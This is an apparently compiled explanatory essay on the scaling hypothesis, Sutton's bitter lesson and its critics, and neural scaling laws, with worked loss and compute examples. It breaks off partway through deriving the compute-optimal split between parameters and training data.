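# The scaling hypothesis, the bitter lesson and the case for smooth progress toward AGI

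## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The scaling hypothesis is the conjecture that AI will become general mostly through increases in scale. On this view, existing learning methods, given enough computing power and data, will keep improving until they cover the full range of human cognitive abilities, without anyone first having to discover a missing ingredient. A longer argument built around the hypothesis starts with a reading of the history of AI, adds measurements of how models improve with size, and concludes that spending heavily on computing power early is safer because it makes the arrival of very capable AI slower and easier to manage.

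The idea is much older than the evidence for it. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the essayist Gwern (2020), traces it to the connectionists, who did early research on artificial neural networks, and to pioneers such as Hans Moravec. Decades ago, these pioneers extrapolated the falling price of computation and expected the first sub-human systems to become feasible in the 2020s. The idea began to look practical in May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of its predecessor. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to.

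### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. *Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to" and a vocabulary that runs from "a" and "aardvark" to "zucchini". A good model gives "drink" or "study" a far higher probability than "aardvark". The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion.

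Pretraining sets the model's parameters, which start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model takes a sequence from the training data and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. A formula called the loss scores how badly it did. The backpropagation algorithm then traces that score back through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the true sequence becomes a little more likely. The cycle repeats on more text, an enormous number of times. The right prediction is whatever token came next, so nobody has to label the data and pretraining can use almost any text.

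The pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Making it useful takes a second stage, post-training, which today relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt (for example, by whether the program it wrote passes its tests), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn in this stage to solve science problems and write code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

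How much each stage contributes is less clear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, attributes the intelligence of modern AI to pretraining and regards most other methods as ways of harnessing it. Yet OpenAI's own figures show that GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower pretraining loss than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. Both could be right if post-training only works on a strong pretrained model. But the best-measured part of the scaling argument concerns pretraining alone, so the argument depends heavily on how much pretraining contributes to the gains from later stages.

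### Compute and loss

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is the work a machine doing 10^15 operations per second would do in 3,640 days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute used to run a finished model is called inference compute, and it increases when the model works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

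Loss is the model's average prediction error, and lower is better. For a text of T predicted tokens the formula is:

loss = −(1/T) × the sum of ln p(token), where p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next.

If each word in Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", is one token, a model that sees "I" has to predict the other three words in turn. The probabilities here are invented.

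| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6.91, and dividing by the three tokens gives a loss of 2.30. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.02 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the loss would drop to 2.07, even though 0.04 is still a low probability.

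The loss is also often called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 10 in the example, meaning that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits (3.32 here). Greene points out that this is the smallest average number of bits per token in which anyone who has the model could store the text and recover it exactly. A better predictor is therefore also a better compressor, and Pachocki uses the two words interchangeably.

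Because a model can memorise its training data, researchers measure loss on held-out text that it has never seen. A loss of 2.30 is meaningful only for a particular text and a particular way of splitting it into tokens. Mowshowitz raises this objection to proposals to compare companies by their models' loss, since changing the tokenizer or the dataset changes the score without changing how good the model is.

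### AGI, transformative AI, timelines and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. The common core is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but nearly every author adds something to that or takes something away. OpenAI has used two versions. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which chief executive Sam Altman wrote in February 2023, describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", while its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with the batteries psychologists use on people, which yields a score from 0 to 100 per cent. The researcher François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks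 that are new to it.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort these definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks counts. They would rather drop the term "AGI". They argue that humans are specialists too, but cannot see it because they share the same blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is bad at chess by a computer's standard.

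Whether AGI already exists can depend on how it is defined. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those that require a full human-like cognitive profile or efficient learning. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without data on how much labour the systems replace. One person chose and scored the definitions, so this is a fair illustration more than a result.

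People who care about AI's consequences and want to avoid that argument use the term "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version lists several ways to qualify. For example, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people. It would also qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then transforms the world. A system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities, for instance if it were extraordinarily good at a few important sciences, so transformative AI might come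 well before AGI. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser 2019) reports that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it.

Timelines are estimates of how long it will take until AGI, or transformative AI, exists. Some people give a date and others a probability. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. The wording of the target can matter more than any fact about the technology. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those numbers are now dated, but they show that estimates for two similar targets can be 69 years apart. "Ten years" is also ambiguous. It might mean ten years of steady research, or a ten-year pause after which people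 build the system almost at once, and the amount of spare hardware available when the system arrives would be very different in the two cases.

*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human one in virtually every domain. It notes that some people expect this to take months and others hours. Altman's essay measures takeoff from "the initial AGI" to unspecified "more powerful successor systems". Since authors disagree about what AGI is, they also disagree about when takeoff starts, and two people who both predict a slow takeoff may be referring to different periods. Speed is also separate from continuity, because progress can be very fast and still pass through every intermediate level, or it can stall for years and then jump.

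### The seven premises

With those terms in hand, the argument goes like this.

1. General learning methods overtake methods built on human knowledge of a particular domain, as compute gets cheaper. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave this the name "the bitter lesson" in 2019.
2. Loss falls predictably as compute grows. The fitted formulas that describe the fall are scaling laws.
3. Lower loss brings broader abilities. Wei's version is that next-word prediction on a large body of text amounts to learning a huge number of tasks at once, because the next word may turn on grammar in one sentence and on arithmetic in another.
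4. This continues all the way to AGI without a missing ingredient. In Gwern's terms this is the strong scaling hypothesis: find an architecture that scales, train ever larger networks on enough varied data, and sophisticated behaviour emerges as the easiest way to predict it all.
5. The inputs can keep growing for long enough. They include physical compute and data, and also better algorithms, which get more out of each FLOP.
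6. Progress is therefore gradual, and people can see what is coming.
7. Scaling early leaves less compute lying unused, so takeoff is slower. The unused stock is the compute overhang. Altman's sentence on it, which the LessWrong post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces, holds that shorter timelines make a slower takeoff more likely, because they leave "less of a compute overhang".

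The premises of this argument are different kinds of claim and should be judged separately, though people tend to accept or reject them as a package. The claim that general methods win is an interpretation of history, supported by cases that somebody has to choose. The fall in loss with compute is a measured regularity, which a company can check by training a larger model and seeing whether its loss fits the curve. The claim that the same process reaches AGI is a conjecture. No scaling law specifies the loss at which general intelligence begins, even if it fits every model so far perfectly. Whether the inputs can keep growing is largely a question about money, chips and electricity. The overhang claim is about strategy. It compares a world in which companies scaled early with one in which they held back, and we can observe only one of them.

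Accepting one premise also doesn't commit anyone to the next. Gwern ascribed to DeepMind, as of 2020, a "weak scaling hypothesis", which holds that large scale is necessary but researchers must still invent the important components one by one. Someone with this view can agree that loss falls predictably and that abilities improve as it falls, but still deny that this process will continue to AGI by itself. Gwern had come round to the strong version, but wrote "I don't know" about what a further large drop in loss would bring, and added that nobody else seemed to know either.

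Recent data show how the step from predictable loss to gradual progress can fail, although it looks like the safest step in the argument. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to the series and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This need not contradict a scaling law, which relates loss to compute rather than to time. A company that suddenly trains with far more compute can stay on its scaling curve while its loss falls much faster from one year to the next. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which would help to show whether this is what happened. The acceleration may also not be real. The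 philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains it.

In his essay, the best-known statement of the overhang argument, Altman prefers a gradual transition and a slow takeoff. But he also thinks that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and he expects even a transition that starts slowly to go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

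## The bitter lesson: general methods against built-in knowledge

The premise that general methods win in the long run comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short blog post in which Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it, so he had spent decades on one side of the debate he described.

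### Sutton's argument

The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but a typical research project lasts only a few years, so Sutton argues that researchers plan as if compute were fixed. If it were, almost the only way to improve a program would be to build in what people already know about the problem, such as what makes a chess position strong. Sutton grants that this always helps at first and that researchers enjoy it, but he argues that the program later stops improving and a simpler method with far more compute overtakes it. He calls the lesson bitter because the researchers wanted methods built on their own understanding to win.

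Sutton's conclusion requires both cheaper compute and a further claim, that built-in knowledge limits how much a program can gain from extra compute. Suppose built-in knowledge makes a program as strong as a plain one with 100 times the compute, and compute per dollar doubles every two years (both numbers are invented). The plain program needs about 13 years (log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings) to reach the other program's present strength. But the program with built-in knowledge can run on the new hardware too, and if it gains as much from each doubling, it keeps its lead.

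Sutton supports this claim mostly with points about how researchers behave. He sees no conflict in principle between building in knowledge and scaling, but researchers who spend time writing knowledge in have less time for scaling, and they become committed to their approach. His one technical reason is that built-in knowledge complicates a method and makes it less suited to large amounts of compute. His argument rests on the view that the world is endlessly complex, so any set of concepts people write in will be too simple.

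He argues that two kinds of method, search and learning, avoid the limit. Search tries many possible courses of action and checks where each one leads. Learning adjusts a system using data or its own experience. A programmer with more compute can search further or train for longer without any new insight into the problem.

### Four cases

The essay's first example is chess, where most researchers had tried to program in human understanding of the game. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue instead used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who published rough notes on the essay, says it searched up to about 200 million positions a second on custom-built chips. But he also shows that Deep Blue used a lot of chess knowledge. It scored positions on about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature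 gave a rook about half the usual credit for its file when the pawn blocking the file might move off it by capturing an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls the system a hybrid, so its victory supports the use of search much more than it counts against built-in knowledge.

Go took another twenty years. A Go position has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and early programmers relied on hand-written patterns and rules of thumb to avoid searching through them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks. One network suggested moves, and another, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a position. The distributed version that DeepMind described in *Nature* that year used 1,202 ordinary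 processors and 176 graphics chips.

In speech recognition, the contest between the two approaches began in the 1970s with a competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Many entrants built in knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. The hidden Markov model replaced their methods. It treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the sounds the speaker intends. Each state produces a stretch of audio with some probability, and the model learns these probabilities from recordings. The computational linguist Anna Rogers (2026) quotes Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, as saying that every time he fired a linguist, "the performance of the speech recognizer goes up". The DARPA competition only partly supports the bitter lesson, because Harpy, the program that met the agency's target, searched a large network of permitted pronunciations that its builders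 had put together from linguistic knowledge. Sutton writes that the statistical methods did much more computation, but he gives no figures for speech recognition.

The clearest break came in computer vision. Researchers used to design image features by hand. They wrote programs that looked for edges, or used SIFT, a method for describing small patches of an image so that a computer can match them after the object has turned or changed size. In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It had learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled images, in five or six days on two consumer graphics cards. In that time the cards could have performed at most about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a 200,000th of what OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. So a fairly small amount of compute can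 overturn a field, as long as it is much more than people in that field were using before.

### What counts as a general method

Sutton never defines "general method", though the whole premise depends on it. A workable definition is that a method is general if people can apply it to a new domain by changing only the data, the rules or the reward, and if its performance keeps rising with compute without people adding more domain knowledge. The second condition is close to how Sutton now explains himself. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation and not with human input. Both conditions are matters of degree, and some of the best-known AI systems meet one much better than the other.

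Convolution is an awkward example for Sutton. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so it responds to a cat in the corner much as it does to a cat in the middle. Researchers built this knowledge about images into the network. Sutton nevertheless counts convolutional networks as a victory for general methods, although later in the essay he lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, and convolution builds in a symmetry.

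A fairer test is whether convolution limits what a network can gain from scale. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which have far less knowledge of images built in. The transformers did somewhat worse when trained on about a million images but better with up to 300 million, as Sutton would predict. But in 2023 a DeepMind team trained large convolutional networks with comparable compute and found that they matched the transformers. Convolution seems to help networks learn from less data when data is scarce and to do little harm when it isn't. It therefore belongs with the general methods, though Sutton's essay doesn't give this reason.

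Attention, the central operation of the transformer, is more clearly a general method. It lets each token draw on every other token, and training determines which ones matter. This structure is also built in, but it contains hardly any information about language, so researchers could reuse it for images and proteins with few changes.

The clearest comparison is between AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaZero. AlphaGo began by imitating moves from human games, and its designers gave it some hand-made features of the board. AlphaZero used neither, and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules by playing against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games. AlphaZero became stronger than AlphaGo. In chess, it examined around a thousandth as many positions per second as the best conventional program, because what it had learned replaced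 much of the search.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that DeepMind had removed less built-in knowledge from its systems than it claimed, and he doubted that they would do as well without the rest. AlphaZero still used convolution and tree search, and it had an exact simulator of each game, which nobody has for a business negotiation. Marcus also quoted a 1989 paper on convolution in which Yann LeCun, later a prominent opponent of built-in knowledge, wrote that generalisation improves as the amount of built-in knowledge increases.

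DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids, fails the first condition because it can't be applied to other problems, such as chess. The 2021 version has a lot of geometry built in, for instance a step that makes the estimated distances among any three amino acids consistent. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who credited the rapid progress on protein folding to combining such domain knowledge with machine learning. Rezende thought the bitter lesson applied more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. Yet AlphaFold 3, in 2024, dropped the special machinery for handling rotations, used a more generic method of generating structures, and covered more kinds of molecule. Goldfeder and colleagues make a distinction that fits this case well. As systems scale, their builders need to know less about proteins, but a system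 still benefits from working only on proteins.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) puts even that in question. It describes general-purpose language models that designed new proteins with reasoning and code, a job for which biologists normally use specialised models such as RFdiffusion. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their target, with at least one success for each target. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with a rate of 19 per cent in RFdiffusion's original paper, though the two studies used different sets of targets.

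The computer benchmarks look better for OpenAI. On the task of designing a protein around a given piece of structure, 43.7 per cent of the designs from an unreleased internal model met the criteria, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it has not shown design from start to finish, and that the models may have memorised some of the benchmark material. The laboratory result is therefore a hybrid, much as Deep Blue was. Still, nobody built GPT-6 for biology, and it is striking evidence for Sutton that a model which also writes software comes anywhere near a dedicated protein designer. The evidence would be stronger with a curve showing the success rate rising as the general model grows.

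### Objections and replies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main complaint is that the human work has moved rather than disappeared. People used to write features, and now they design the network, choose the training regime and assemble enormous datasets. He gives the example of a stop sign with bits of tape on it, which a vision network for self-driving cars read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red and recognises red in almost any light. Engineers could build that ability in or label enough images for the network to learn it, and Brooks thinks labelling builds in knowledge just as much. He would judge a method by everything it requires, including electricity and human ingenuity.

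Brooks is right that the work moved, but it moved to training methods, which are useful in every domain where people train networks, not just in one like a hand-written chess feature. The ingenuity per domain can therefore fall even while the total rises. A commenter under his post suggested encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. This may be the best suggestion in the exchange, though the commenter added that it isn't at all obvious how to do it.

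Shimon Whiteson, who works on reinforcement learning at Oxford, defended built-in knowledge in a Twitter thread the same month. He argued that researchers had tried many ideas about what to build in and discarded nearly all of them, as happens in any science, but that the few that survived, such as convolution, were as important to modern AI as compute. He also turned Sutton's point about complexity against him, arguing that because the world is so complex, search and learning would get nowhere without good starting assumptions, and the real question is which ones to make. This argument is hard to rebut, and Sutton came close to conceding it in his later remark about fancy algorithms. They still disagree about which knowledge to build in, since Whiteson would accept whatever works, while Sutton wants researchers to be suspicious of anything that resembles how they believe they think.

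Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought that Sutton had overlooked the role of data. His essay *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019) relies on the standard statistical result that a flexible method can find patterns unaided when data is plentiful, but needs assumptions supplied by people when data is scarce. AlphaGo could generate as many games as it needed, but a self-driving car meets dangerous situations that are rare and always a bit different. Welling expected that handling these would require models of how the world produces what the car sees.

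Driving has since become a test of this. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, says that the newest self-driving companies trained largely in simulation, with great success. Khurram Javed, who co-founded the new company Oak Lab with Sutton, answers that teams of engineers built those simulators and kept correcting them whenever they didn't match real roads. This is roughly Welling's position, in that people could manufacture the data because they knew enough about driving.

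Critics also charge that Sutton picked his cases after he knew how they had turned out. Nielsen points to computing tasks where human understanding still wins. Nobody trains a neural network to serve as a pocket calculator or an operating system, and better mathematics has contributed far more to factoring large numbers than faster chips have. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these tasks as not AI comes close to defining AI as whatever the older methods found difficult. Marcus, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), observed that Sutton's examples come from closed-ended domains such as games and object classification, whereas common sense is open-ended. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) reports a similar worry from Katherine Bailey, that Sutton may be right only about the limited tasks researchers use as benchmarks.

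There is some more systematic evidence, but not much. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study that found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles in twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. That study used language models to rate the papers' titles and abstracts, so it measured which approaches researchers chose, whether those approaches worked well or were just fashionable. Another study cited in the article is more useful because it compared methods directly. It found that general techniques for stabilising neural network training improved reinforcement-learning agents more than techniques designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

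The best answer to the charge that Sutton selected favorable examples is what happened after he published in March 2019, more than a year before GPT-3. Language is about as open-ended as a domain can be, and researchers had long relied on hand-built linguistic knowledge to work on it. If language models are a case of the bitter lesson, then the lesson held in a case that nobody could have chosen in advance to favor it.

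### Whether language models confirm the lesson

Large language models appear to fit the bitter lesson. Their training objective is simple, their architecture contains almost no linguistics, and their gains came with scale. Many people cite Sutton's essay to justify building ever larger models, but Sutton himself is less sure. When Dwarkesh Patel raised this in the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Sutton agreed that language models are a way of using massive computation, but added that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another instance of the mistake he had warned about.

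Sutton's deeper complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say, which he denies amounts to a model of the world. In his view, it has no goal outside the text and gets no feedback from what happens afterwards on whether its response was right. Patel objected that models which win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seem to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

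In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers argues that Sutton's essay covers knowledge that researchers build into their systems, but not knowledge that arrives through the training data. In chess or Go, a computer can generate data freely and choose which positions to study, but people have to write text before a model can train on it, and the quality of that text depends on why they wrote it. Rogers concludes that scaling made the field more dependent on human knowledge. She says developers now choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, and likens this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules, with hundreds of examples now replacing each rule.

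She has found a real gap, but the comparison with rules goes too far for ordinary pretraining. A linguist has to understand grammar to write one, but an engineer can improve a model by adding another billion web pages without understanding anything on them. Language models therefore count as confirmation of the bitter lesson as the 2019 essay words it. Under Sutton's 2026 wording, which says that methods should not scale with human input, they count only as long as the supply of human text lasts. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says they are both a positive and a negative example, because they enabled an enormous amount of scaling but the finite internet will eventually hold them back. He calls using synthetic data to get around this limit "a big mistake", because any program that generates such data will be tiny compared with the world.

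Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had already proposed an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that the field is using up the high-quality human data that can still improve its strongest systems, and that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. In their view, agents should instead learn over long periods by acting in an environment, with rewards based on measurable effects rather than a person's opinion of the answer. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

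AlphaProof also shows why others think researchers need not choose between human data and experience, since it used both. Patel argued in the interview that pretraining gives a model a reasonable first guess, so it gets enough answers right to begin learning from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and then scaled, but that in practice this has always turned out badly because they become locked in, though he said he was speculating about the reason. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask replied that evolution and human culture have already done a vast amount of computation, which a system that learns everything from scratch has to repeat. If compute is what matters, he argued, inheriting the results is more efficient.

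In a later monologue for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that work along the lines Sutton describes. AI companies have meanwhile gone ahead with the combination in post-training, but this doesn't quite settle the matter in Patel's favour. Rogers cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that current reinforcement learning needs more knowledge engineering than pretraining did, since people have to design the tasks and the checks.

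### How far the lesson reaches

Even a reader who accepts all of this learns very little about how fast AI will progress. Sutton gives no dates and no formula relating compute to performance. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and guesses that the AlphaZero approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue if anybody had tried it in 1997. A lesson that takes twenty years to come true may be useless to someone choosing a research project.

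The wait also depends on how fast compute grows. Brooks noted in 2019 that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year towards twenty. The plain program in the example above needs about 13 years to make up its hundredfold disadvantage if compute doubles every two years, and about 133 if it doubles every twenty. A company can shorten the wait by spending more, since a tenfold budget equals 3.3 doublings, but then the result depends on investors as much as on engineers. Sutton told Patel that his lesson was an observation about one period of 70 years and need not hold for the next 70.

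A general method also need not produce a general system. DeepMind's MuZero, which followed AlphaZero, learned 57 Atari games as well as the board games. Patel, citing Toby Ord, noted that DeepMind trained a separate agent for each game. Sutton replied that DeepMind had never set out to build one agent for all of them. That may be true, but it means MuZero's success is not evidence that one agent could learn them all.

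Sutton doesn't believe that scale alone will take current methods to general intelligence. He thinks language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that the most important missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep updating parameters while in use. He proposes new algorithms for this. One gives each parameter its own learning rate so that new learning doesn't overwrite old, and another keeps adding new random units to the network as it learns. His position is therefore much closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than to the strong one.

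## Scaling laws: how prediction error falls as compute grows

Scaling laws describe how fast a model improves with compute, which Sutton's lesson leaves out. They measure improvement only by the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it wasn't trained on. Researchers fit a formula to the losses of many small training runs and use it to estimate the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. The premise that loss falls predictably with compute has more measurements behind it than any other in the argument, but those measurements are messier than the word "law" suggests.

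### Power laws and straight lines

Most scaling laws are power laws, in which one quantity equals a constant times another quantity raised to a fixed power. For loss L and compute C:

L = k × C^(−α)

Experiments supply the constants k and α. The exponent α determines how fast the loss falls. If compute grows m times, the loss shrinks to m^(−α) of what it was, whatever the starting point. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

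log L = log k − α × log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. A power law therefore looks straight on a graph whose axes both go up in powers of ten, and anyone can extend it with a ruler. The straight line is a bit deceptive, because each step along the compute axis requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

No real loss can follow this formula down to zero. "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to" has many reasonable continuations, and no amount of compute will reveal which one the writer picked. Many formulas therefore include an irreducible loss, E, which even a perfect predictor would have:

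L = E + k × C^(−α)

Only the reducible loss, the part above E, then forms a straight line on the logarithmic graph. The total loss flattens out as it approaches E. The two formulas can be hard to tell apart over the range of a typical experiment, but they give very different predictions far beyond it.

### The first measurements

Since at least the early 1990s, theorists had expected error to fall as a power law in the amount of training data, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured the exponents for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they trained leading network designs on subsets of the data, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that performed best on each subset.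 The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four areas, but far more slowly than the theorists had predicted. The exponent was about 0.30 for speech recognition, 0.13 for translation and 0.066 for predicting the next word. At these rates, halving the error in speech recognition takes ten times as much data, and halving the loss in word prediction takes about 39,000 times as much.

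Hestness and colleagues found nothing that made the curve steeper. Changing the design of the network moved the whole curve up or down but did not change its slope, and two quite different kinds of network had almost exactly the same exponent for predicting words. An improvement that only lowers the curve is equivalent to multiplying the amount of data by a constant. For example, a better training algorithm lowered the loss of models that predict text letter by letter by about 5 per cent, which at their exponent of roughly 0.095 is equivalent to about 1.7 times as much data.

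*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended this work at OpenAI to the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the others were plentiful, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

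With an exponent of 0.050, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a cut of only 3.4 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

Gwern's essay on the scaling hypothesis quotes a similar formula from the GPT-3 work, loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. The first row below uses GPT-3's training compute, and each later row uses ten times as much as the one before.

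| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,640 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 36,400 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 364,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 3,640,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.24 | 3.5 |

A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 28 per cent, and each tenfold increase lowers it by slightly less than the one before.

### Splitting a budget between parameters and data

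A company with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a lot. In training, each parameter costs about 6 FLOP per token. The model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and the backward pass that works out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute is therefore:

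C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the official figure.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models, with the best model size N growing as C^0.73 and the best amount of training data D only as C^0.27. Over the next two years, developers followed this advice and built models with 178 billion, 280 billion and 530 billion parameters, each trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

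Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, re-examined the question at DeepMind with more than 400 models, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in several ways. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss that any of them reached at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each one, and found the bottom of the resulting valley. Both methods showed parameters and tokens growing about equally fast. Finally, they fitted a single formula to all the results:

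L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which should equal the unpredictability of the text itself. The N term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the D term is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best split follows from this formula by calculus. With the budget fixed, D equals C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

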